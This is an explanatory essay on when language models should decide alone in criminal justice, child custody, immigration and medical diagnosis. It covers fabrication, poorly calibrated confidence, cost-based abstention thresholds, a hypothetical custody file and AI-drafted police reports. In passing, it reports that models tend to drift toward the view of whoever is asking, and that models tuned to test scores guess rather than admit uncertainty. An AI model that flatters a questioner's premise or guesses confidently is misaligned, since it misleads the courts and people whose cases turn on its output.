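# When Language Models Should Not Decide Alone: Criminal Justice, Child Custody, Immigration and Medical Diagnosis

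## How a language model enters a decision about a person

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Police forces, courts, immigration offices and clinics have begun to use them in individual cases to summarise interviews, look up rules and draft documents. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 police tasks in England and Wales that LLMs could take on within five years, many of them already in trials.

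In most of these uses, a person still signs the order, the refusal or the prescription, but relies on information that more and more often comes from a model. The dispute in all four fields is about which jobs need a human decision-maker, which should be closed to a model even with human supervision, and which a model might do by itself.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

An LLM builds its reply one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far (the request, any supplied documents and the words already written) to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers set those probabilities by training the model to predict the next piece of existing text, and then train it further to make its replies more accurate and helpful. This process does not guarantee that a finished sentence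 is true. Newer systems can search documents or review their own drafts, which helps, but the model processes the search results and revisions in the same way as any other text.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication, in which a model invents content and states it as fact, to this training. When nothing in the text separates a true statement from a false one, the model will sometimes produce the false one. Most tests of models then score a lucky guess higher than an admission of uncertainty, so developers who tune for test scores also tune for guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this account along with a mathematical argument that no LLM can avoid fabrication on every input, and more hopeful evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

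Language models often give wrong answers without expressing doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete form, and coded the answers for hedges such as "might" or "I think". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), but hedging was nearly useless as a warning sign. It scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so other configurations may do better. Still, a caseworker can't reliably judge whether a paragraph is right by how sure it sounds.

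### How this differs from a risk score

Courts had statistical help long before LLMs. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release someone before trial. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the PSA uses nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, prior convictions and missed court dates, to predict three events: failure to appear, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026) reports that the weights on the factors appear to come from a standard statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. So a clerk who enters the same facts always gets the same number.

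Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write such a score as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the set of recorded facts. They write a judge's own forecast as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant factors missing from the data, such as remorse, and *ε* for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. An LLM falls between the two. Because it takes in free text, it can pick up some of *U*, which is an advantage over a nine-factor score, but it also picks up some of the noise, such as the adjectives an irritated officer chose for the arrest report. It can also produce different text from the same file on different days.

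Risk scores are not especially accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, which found that the tools had a 64% to 73% chance of ranking a person who later missed a hearing or was arrested again above one who did not, compared with 50% for random guessing. But researchers could measure this accuracy, because courts record both outcomes. Calder and colleagues point out that a summary has no such ground truth, because people disagree about what a good summary is.

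The person affected also has less information to check and challenge when a court uses a language model. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the person's result on all nine factors and all three scores in every report, so a defendant can find a wrong conviction date and object to it. Commercial scores can be less transparent. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the case of Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whose sentencing judge had seen a score from a product called COMPAS. Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire but not how much each one counted, because the vendor kept the weights as a trade secret. An LLM has no short list of factors to disclose, and the same process that wrote its summary also writes any explanation it gives.

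### One file, five jobs

A model can summarise the record in a case, search the rules, draft the reasons for a decision, recommend an outcome, or decide the case itself. A hypothetical family court file shows what can go wrong in each of these five jobs.

Tomas and Irena have separated, and Tomas wants their six-year-old son Leo to stay with him every other weekend. The file is 240 pages long. On page 31, a teacher writes that Tomas was unsteady and slurring his words when he collected Leo one afternoon in March. On page 118, the hospital doctor who saw him that evening writes "possible drug reaction", suspects a new blood-pressure tablet and orders a blood test. The test result, on page 203, shows no alcohol or illegal drugs. On page 164, Irena tells a social worker, through an interpreter, that Tomas drank too much before Leo was born.

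A clerk asks the model to *summarise the record* in two pages. The summary has to omit nearly everything, and may omit page 203. It may also change "possible drug reaction" to "drug-related episode". Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn of a similar error in clinics, where the same phrase becomes "drug allergy". The summary may also add details, such as calling Leo "visibly frightened" when nobody in the file wrote that. Police in Hertfordshire, England, encountered the same problem when they tried out a tool that drafts witness statements. Calder and colleagues report that one draft gave a woman "average height and brown hair", though no one had described her in the interview.

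How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In an evaluation cited by Mukundan and colleagues, 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits contained fabrications and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. Current models probably invent less than GPT-4, which is now old. Selection is harder to eliminate, because every summary has to leave things out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) reports a test in which two models summarised 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. With no role assigned, one model cut criminal judgments averaging 2,940 words to 337. When the prompt assigned the role of judge, prosecutor or attorney, the choice of facts shifted to suit the role, even when the prompt asked for balance. These models were also older, but a summary made for Irena's lawyer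 could still leave out different facts from one made for the judge, and both would look neutral.

Next the clerk asks the model to *search the rules*. Because the request now contains the phrase "drug-related episode", the search returns guidance on parents who misuse drugs and misses anything about parents who fall ill from a prescription. Many legal and policing tools first retrieve passages from a collection of documents and have the model write from those. This reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it, and if nobody updates the collection, the model works from old law. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of LLMs on court work, distinguishes three errors: citing a provision or precedent that does not exist, omitting one that the legal standard requires, and applying a real one whose conditions the facts do not meet. Tomas now faces a real rule about drug misuse that does not apply to him.

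The judge then has the model *draft the reasons* for limiting the visits. The draft has to connect the facts to the rule, and the model can fill a gap in the file with a claim such as "the father has not addressed his drug use", even though nobody asked him about any drug use. It also drops the words "before Leo was born" from Irena's remark, which makes the remark look like part of a pattern. Polished prose makes these errors harder to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy when it could draw on retrieved sources, but the examiners found that its written work, despite its style, had "invented a problem not present in the case".

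The reasons a model drafts may also not be the actual reasons for its result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, used a commercial model whose provider bills for hidden reasoning but never shows it. A fluent assessment therefore gave no assurance that the stated grounds had produced the result. Human judges rationalise too, but they are held to their stated reasons on appeal.

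When asked to *recommend an outcome*, the model returns one line, "supervised visits, two hours a fortnight", which leaves out all the doubt on page 118. If it adds "high risk", that phrase, unlike a PSA score, is not based on a count of past cases. The wording of the question can also alter a fact. *TriBench-Ko* includes leading prompts because models tend to drift toward the view of whoever is asking, and a clerk who types "given the father's drug use, is supervision enough?" has already assumed the drug use, which is the main issue.

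It is not yet clear whether a model's recommendations are fairer than a person's. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed a weaker halo effect than people (letting one good quality influence the judgment of everything else), but a stronger tendency to credit victims with extra virtue. The results varied between models and between runs.

There is also evidence that recommendations help human reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 188 California debt cases that had ended in default judgments. It found defects requiring amendment in 32% of them and defects that ruled out any judgment in 4%, so the existing process was already missing many problems. In a simulated court, reviewers who received a model's recommendations with citations to the case file were 6.0% more accurate and over 25% faster.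 Checking debt paperwork against a list of requirements is very different from choosing a home for a child. Even so, a recommendation with page references might well have directed the judge in Leo's case to page 203, which a tired person with 240 pages to read could easily miss.

Finally, the model can *decide*. Its order takes effect, with every earlier error in it, before Tomas has had a chance to respond. The order also becomes part of the record, so "drug-related episode" is now a court finding, and the next police officer or social worker who summarises a file on Tomas will start from it. Calder and colleagues describe errors building up in the same way when one tool's output becomes another's input. They worry especially about guilty pleas, which end 61% of Crown Court cases in England and Wales, because a faulty case summary can then reach the sentencing judge without being tested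 at trial.

### When a model is used alone

A model is *used alone* whenever its output determines the outcome, either because no person decides or because the person deciding adopts the output without checking it independently. This can happen in the earlier jobs as well as the last.

Even if the judge in Leo's case reads the two-page summary carefully and writes the whole order, the judge can weigh only the facts in the summary, which omits page 203. A caseworker who reads only the summary of an asylum interview has the same problem, so the UK Home Office's summary tool can affect decisions even though officials make them. *Human review*, by contrast, means that a person with the time, information and authority to reach a different result examines the case before the decision takes effect.

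UK data protection law makes a similar distinction. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted tests for that phrase. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) calls for a reviewer who can change the result, understands the system's limits, steps in before the decision applies, and takes into account the data behind it. Occasional spot checks are not enough. The judge with the two-page summary can change the result and steps in before it applies, but arguably does not take into account the data behind it.

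Calling a system "decision support" doesn't establish that a person checks its output. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations class their systems this way, and infers that many of those systems keep some human involvement. That is probably true, but a person can be involved in a decision and still do much less than check the system's output.

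A summary can influence its reader's judgment even if the reader later opens the file. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products from Amazon's AI summaries and from customer reviews, in varying order. Whichever they read first anchored their opinion. Reviews read second could still shift it, but summaries read second could not, and people often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The participants were judging products and had only a few reviews to read, not a 240-page file. If the result carries over to casework, reading the record after the summary helps, but reading it first helps more. Whether busy officials do either depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion or to stop looking once it has given an answer.

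### What the four fields share, and where they differ

Criminal justice, child custody, immigration and medicine have different laws and professions. One thing they share is that a wrong decision can do serious harm that is hard to undo. If Tomas wins an appeal after two years, Leo will be eight, and no court can give back the weekends they lost. Months in a cell, removal to a country where someone faces torture, and a delay in finding a tumour can't be undone either.

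The people concerned also have very little bargaining power. Tomas cannot choose another family court, an asylum seeker cannot apply to an agency other than the Home Office, and a patient who could in theory get a second opinion will not arrange one from an emergency bed. A shopper who distrusts a product summary can buy elsewhere, which helps drive out bad products, but that pressure is mostly missing here.

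The records are also incomplete. People wrote them in a hurry, often about a stranger and sometimes through an interpreter. LLMs handle missing information badly. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key reference from their questions (asking, say, which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming the chief), the models asked for clarification or declined only 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The models hedged their wrong answers about as often as before. A model working from a case file with a missing page constantly faces this sort of question, and the safer response is to abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a person.

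These fields differ mainly in whether anyone finds out if a judgment was right. A diagnosis is often tested later, by a biopsy or when the patient returns. Mukundan and colleagues note that researchers could compare a system's reading of retinal photographs with the judgment of ophthalmologists for diabetic eye disease, which is visible in the image. Such a comparison lets a hospital count the system's errors, though it does not prove the system safe in any particular clinic. Predictions in criminal justice are harder to check, because courts can test a forecast of rearrest only for the people they release, and an arrest reflects where the police were looking as well as what the person did.

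Decisions about custody and credibility usually can't be checked against a known right answer. No one will see the childhood Leo would have had under the other order, and a government that refuses an asylum seeker as not credible seldom learns whether the story was true. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out more generally that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. A court can measure how often a model agrees with its judges, but if the judges have been getting a certain kind of case wrong, a model that copies them will still score very well.

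## When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

If a model abstains in Leo's case, a judge has to read the file and the family has to wait. If it answers wrongly, Leo may lose two years of weekends with his father. Whether the model should answer depends on how those two harms compare and how likely the answer is to be right. C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The same calculation applies to a model that can refer a case to a person.

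### The referral threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a referral. A referral always costs *r*. An answer costs nothing if it is right and *L* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*L*. The model should answer only if

(1 − *p*)*L* < *r*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *r*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong order does 100 units of harm and referring the case to a person does 2. If the model is 95% likely to be right, letting it answer does 5 units of harm on average, so the case should go to a person. At 99%, the average harm falls to 1 unit, so the model should answer. The two options do equal harm at 98%.

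The threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of the referral cost to the error cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the error cost at 1, so a referral cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. It also notes that the exact probability isn't needed. A system only has to determine whether *p* is above 0.8, so it can answer whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

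Putting numbers on *L* and *r* is harder. In *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of models that match court citations to legal holdings, Demir (2026) knew of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, and would let the lawyer or firm using the tool decide. Leaving that decision to the user is more worrying in a public office, because the office pays *r* from its own budget while the person affected by the decision bears most of *L*. An office that ignores that person's losses will set the threshold too low.

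### When the person can also be wrong

So far the rule assumes that the person who receives the case always decides it correctly. If that person errs at rate *h*, a referral costs *r* + *hL*, and the threshold falls to

*p* > 1 − *h* − *r*/*L*.

If the judge is wrong in 15% of cases (*h* = 0.15) and the costs are the same as before, the probability of being right that a model needs to justify answering instead of referring the case falls from 98% to 83%. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time has an average cost of 10 per answer. That is more than the cost of referral to an infallible judge, which is 2, but less than the average cost of referral to a judge who is wrong in 15% of cases, which is 17.

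The strongest argument for letting a model decide is that it only has to do better than the office that would otherwise handle the case, and many of these offices are overstretched. In the California debt cases described earlier, the existing process let through defects that required amendment in about a third of the judgments.

Delay strengthens the argument further, because *r* includes the harm of waiting. If a man sits in a cell until somebody reads his file, *r* might be 10 instead of 2, and the threshold drops to 75%. Each referral also lengthens the queue for everybody behind it, which raises *r*, and reviewers who hurry to clear the queue make more mistakes, which raises *h*. A very strict threshold can therefore make the reviewers it relies on less accurate.

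For this argument, though, *h* must be how often an office's staff would be wrong on the cases the model refers, not their average error rate. Those may be unusual cases that people also find hard. But a judge can try to fill a gap in the file by phoning the hospital or asking Tomas what happened in March, which a model with only the file can't do. On files with missing pages, the judge's error rate may therefore be well below average while the model's is above average.

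It also requires measuring *h* and *p* against known right answers, which family courts and asylum offices mostly lack. A claim that their staff are wrong in 15% of cases would be a guess, and so would the 83%.

### Two kinds of error need two thresholds

A single *L* treats all mistakes as equally bad, but refusing a genuine refugee does different harm from accepting a false claim. Let *q* be the probability that the correct answer is yes: the claimant is a refugee, or the patient has a serious illness. If the model answers yes on its own, the harm of a wrongful yes occurs with probability 1 − *q*. If it answers no, the harm of a wrongful no occurs with probability *q*. The same reasoning as before then gives two thresholds for *q*, and cases between them go to a person.

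The table keeps *r* at 2 and assumes an infallible reviewer. The costs are invented, and people will disagree about them.

| Decision | Cost of a wrongful no | Cost of a wrongful yes | Model may say no if *q* is below | Model may say yes if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant asylum | 100 | 10 | 2% | 80% |
| Send a patient to emergency care | 100 | 5 | 2% | 60% |
| Move a child to the other parent | 100 | 100 | 2% | 98% |

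On these numbers, a model could grant asylum with a fair amount of doubt but could refuse it only when nearly certain. If no model can reliably identify claims with less than a 2% chance of being genuine, it makes sense to use approve-only automation, in which a system may grant a request on its own but may never refuse one. The errors in the medical row are similarly unequal, since a false alarm wastes an evening, while telling someone with a real emergency to wait can kill them. Under-triage is therefore the central concern in the test of ChatGPT Health described in the section on medical diagnosis.

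Leaving a child with a dangerous parent and taking a child from a safe one are both terrible mistakes, so a model deciding custody would have to be almost certain either way, and custody has no obvious equivalent of approve-only automation.

How heavily to weigh each kind of error is partly a political choice. A government that considers a wrongful grant of asylum nearly as bad as a wrongful refusal will have a much higher threshold for granting than one that considers the refusal far worse. Writing the weights down at least makes that choice visible. A single accuracy figure does not, because a model that wrongly refuses ten refugees can have the same accuracy as one that wrongly accepts ten false claims.

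### Why the rule needs calibrated confidence

The rule compares *p* with a threshold, but an office sees only a score that the model or its software reports in place of *p*. The rule works only if that score is well *calibrated*, meaning that it matches accuracy, so answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

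Suppose a model reports 98% confidence in every case but is right in only 90%. With the first set of figures, every case just reaches the threshold, so the model answers them all. Each answer does 10 units of harm on average, while a referral would have done 2. Over 1,000 cases, the answers do 10,000 units of harm, compared with 2,000 if the office had referred every case.

Overconfidence does no damage, however, when a referral would be worse than the model's answer. If the reviewer is wrong in 15% of cases, a referral costs 17, and the model that is right 90% of the time should answer anyway. Overconfidence does damage when the model's reported accuracy is above the threshold but its true accuracy is below it. A model that reports 85% but is right 70% of the time costs 30 per case, compared with 17 for a referral to the same reviewer.

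A model's confidence scores need to be well calibrated, and they also need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every case and is right in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in deciding which cases to refer.

Classification researchers have long known that deciding when to withhold an answer depends on accurate probability estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule for making this decision is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far from the true probabilities.

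With language models, part of the problem comes from training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after it learned to predict text, but matched it less closely after further training.

Telling a model to answer only when it is 90% sure may not make it apply that threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this kind of instruction on 12 versions of small open models with short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon supplied the probability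 that an answer was correct, the threshold had little effect on the models' responses.

Larger models do better, but not well enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and told them the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time.

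The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. The office collects a confidence score for each answer, corrects the scores against past cases with known outcomes, and has ordinary software compare the corrected score with the threshold. In Moon's tests, this arrangement did respond to the threshold. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than the plain "I abstain" instruction. An asylum office therefore shouldn't assume that a correction fitted to last year's claims from one country will work for this year's claims from another.

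### Why models guess

Much of the overconfidence comes from the tests mentioned earlier, which score a lucky guess above admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests. Nine marked every answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Their 2026 paper gives an example of how this affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though a court would be much better off with GPT-5-mini.

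The same incentive gives developers who advertise accuracy a reason to leave out safeguards against wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested one such safeguard by having each of the four larger models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that subtracts a point for each error.

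They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the desired threshold. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 98% threshold in the worked example would require a 49-point penalty, so a model tuned even to their strictest version would still be tuned to guess too often for that job.

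Apart from marking, text prediction itself produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, even when the training data contain no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on country capitals, which appear often in the data, but obscure precedents and rare drug interactions are more like birthdays.

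"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, but it would leave most of a caseworker's questions unanswered.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields that include law and health, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in late October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November, both at maximum effort.

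These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If each of the four models answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, and we ignore partial answers, the model at 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and be right on 72% of the questions it attempted. The model at 50% would be right on 75%, the one at 11% on 93%, and the one at 4% on 97%. Two of the four would then meet the 83% threshold, and none would meet the 98% threshold.

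Such figures go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the figure fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the September and November figures may not be comparable. The test measures recall, and a model with access to the case file or a legal database should need to guess less often.

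Published rates depend heavily on who measures and how. Fortune (2026) found that the hallucination rate OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the model's performance. Both figures are far below 51% because the two organisations were measuring different things. An immigration office would learn more by testing the model on 500 of its own old files than by relying on published rates.

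### Abstention in law and medicine

Demir's study is closer to casework. Each question quotes a passage in which a US court cites an earlier case, and asks which of five holdings (points of law that a case decided) the court gave for it. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheaper models running with little reasoning, so the best available systems may do better.

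Asking for a confidence figure didn't solve the problem. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 91%, well above the 83% threshold.

Demir also tried "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered questions, but abstained on 26% of the questions that included the right holding, which is also a failure. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested models on statutes, found that the older GPT-4o recognised missing evidence in 72% of cases but declined to answer 13% of questions when it had the complete text.

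Combining two models worked better than relying on one. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Adding the second model is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, which must be true in nearly every court.

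When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. The example with *L* = 100 and *r* = 2 has a higher ratio, 50, so a court that accepted it and used models like these would still have people reading most of the citations.

Doctors trust a diagnosis more when several colleagues reach it independently. Agreement between one model's repeated answers deserves less trust, because the answers share the same training and can share the same misconception. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small open model answer each medical exam question eight times. On one standard exam set, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level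 questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

To find better warning signs, Wang and colleagues searched medical texts for evidence against each unanimous answer, showed it to the model and had it answer again. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones, so the check was useful but missed most of the wrong answers. The researchers then combined it with a comparison of the reasons behind the eight answers, and used questions with known answers to set a threshold that aimed for a chosen maximum error rate. With a limit of 15%, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong.

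A hospital would want this kind of guarantee before letting a model answer alone, but the guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the cases used to set the threshold. A 15% limit is also very loose for anything that could kill someone. A simpler measure is to give the model an explicit option to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that this option mattered more on medical questions than a larger model did.

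### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula charges *L* once for each wrong answer, as if the harm ended with that decision. Confident errors usually cost more than this.

One reason is that a confident answer stops other people from looking further. If the model abstains in Leo's case, the judge knows that the question about March is open and looks for the blood test. If the summary contains "drug-related episode", the judge sees no reason to look. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, even though they had been trained in using AI and were free to ignore the suggestions. So when a person has to approve a model's answer, the *h* in the formula is the error rate of someone who has seen that answer, not of someone working from scratch. A later section covers how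 often reviewers catch such errors.

A confident answer also shifts the burden of proof. While the question is open, the court has to establish that Tomas uses drugs before acting on it. Once that finding is in writing, he has to disprove it, which means obtaining the 240-page file, finding page 203 and getting someone to listen. An asylum seeker may have to do the same in a foreign language and against a deadline.

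Wrong legal citations create work for other people. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications by October 2026. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, which a quick search exposes, because an opponent has to read the authority to find that it doesn't support the point.

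Errors are also copied from one record to the next, and each new copy of "drug-related episode" makes the phrase look better supported. The section on child custody describes a fictitious example. The formula can include the harm from this copying. If the phrase influences three later decisions, and each does another 50 units of harm, *L* rises from 100 to 250, and the threshold with an infallible reviewer rises from 98% to 99.2%.

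All of this applies to people as well. A tired social worker can write "drug-related episode", and other people will copy it just as readily. If we count the extra harm from the model's errors, we also have to count it for human errors, which raises *L* on both sides of the comparison. With a reviewer who is wrong in 15% of cases, raising *L* from 100 to 250 moves the threshold only from 83% to 84.2%.

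A hundred caseworkers make somewhat different mistakes, so a claimant whom one of them misjudges may do better with another on appeal. A single model handling all their cases can make the same mistake every time. Suppose it misreads a phrase that interpreters commonly use for one dialect. Its overall error rate might be 5%, lower than the caseworkers', while nearly every speaker of that dialect gets the wrong decision. Running the same model again won't reveal the problem, as the unanimous wrong answers in medicine show.

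One advantage of repeated errors is that someone who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, which no one can do with a hundred caseworkers. But finding the fault requires checking decisions by group as well as on average, and correcting past decisions requires a record of which version of the model handled each file.

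## Policing, evidence and sentencing

A language model can introduce an error into a criminal case long before the case reaches a judge, and that error can send someone to prison. Calder and colleagues divide the criminal process in England and Wales into eight stages, from community policing to probation. Police could use LLMs directly in the first three stages, up to and including the investigation, and the text the LLMs produce can then influence the charge, plea, trial and sentence. For each possible error, Calder and colleagues ask whether it could advance a case that should have stopped or stop one that should have gone ahead.

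### From intelligence to charge

If a language model invents a detail in a witness statement and nobody notices, a weak case may look strong enough to charge. If the defence notices, the witness looks unreliable and a sound case may collapse. Correcting the statement before the witness signs it doesn't fully solve the problem, because police should still list the faulty draft among the unused material. A defence barrister can then use the draft to suggest that the witness changed their story.

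Police intelligence can go wrong in the same way. In 2025, authorities in the English West Midlands banned fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, relying partly on inaccurate police intelligence. The chief constable later told a parliamentary committee that an erroneous result about a match against West Ham had come from Microsoft Copilot, an LLM assistant. The force had believed it came from a Google search. A similar error about a suspect could lead to an arrest.

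Models can also leave out words that matter legally. Safeguards against offensive language may make a model drop or soften swearing in a transcript. But when someone is charged with resisting a police officer, the case may depend on exactly what the officer said during the arrest. A model can also make two officers' statements nearly identical when it rewrites them, which lets the defence suggest that the officers colluded.

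Some omissions do little harm. If a detective asks a model to search thousands of hours of video for a "person on a bicycle", it may miss some frames, but a manual search could take weeks and might never happen. Finding a few cyclists is better than finding none, as long as nobody treats an empty result as proof that no cyclist was there.

Guilty pleas, which let errors go untested, are even more common in the magistrates' courts than in the Crown Court. They end 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts, which complete over 90% of all criminal cases. Defence lawyers advise on the plea after reading the prosecution's papers, so an invented detail that strengthens the prosecution's case could persuade someone to plead guilty. Calder and colleagues see a higher risk in the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate decides a case from written documents in a closed court.

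Most of their 42 examples describe what could happen without estimating how often it would. The examples also cover few benefits, such as reducing the court backlog. Still, English courts have trusted faulty software before, in the Horizon convictions of Post Office branch managers, which the section on accountability covers.

### Police reports drafted by AI

A police report is often the first account of an incident that a prosecutor reads. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained her injunction in a case about federal immigration agents' use of force against protesters, journalists and clergy in the Chicago area. A footnote in her opinion, quoted by Above the Law, describes an agent who asked ChatGPT to write a report's narrative from "a brief sentence about an encounter and several images". Fortune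 (2025) reports that Ellis thought this undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

Ellis had compared the agents' reports with video from their body cameras. One agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the video showed them simply standing at least thirty feet away when agents first used force. Agents also reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them. In the video, agents took a protester's bike and threw it aside.

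ChatGPT's role is uncertain, since people also write false reports without help. But a report on the use of force is supposed to record what the agent saw and why force seemed necessary. One sentence and some photographs don't give a model that information, so it fills the gaps with what such reports usually contain, probably a justification for using force. If prosecutors then charge the protester with assaulting an agent, the invented justification becomes evidence against the protester. A court needs the prompt and the first draft to find out whether the agent or the model introduced an error.

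A California law, SB 524, preserves part of this evidence. According to CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025), police agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI. The officer must sign the report. LCW's *SB 524* (2025) adds that every page must include the program's name and the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."

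A California Legislature analysis of a bill requiring law enforcement to disclose its use of AI cites reports that several agencies were testing a report-writing program called Draft One and largely keeping it secret. Police chiefs and an officers' association opposed the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The bill's author accepted that AI saves officers time. Senator Jesse Arreguín argued in his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that the contents of a police report can influence whether someone loses their freedom.

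The law helps a defence lawyer find an invented sentence, but it can't guarantee that the officer looked for one before signing. Under the same law, only the final report counts as the officer's statement, so a Californian lawyer may find it harder than an English barrister to present a discarded draft as an earlier, contradictory account.

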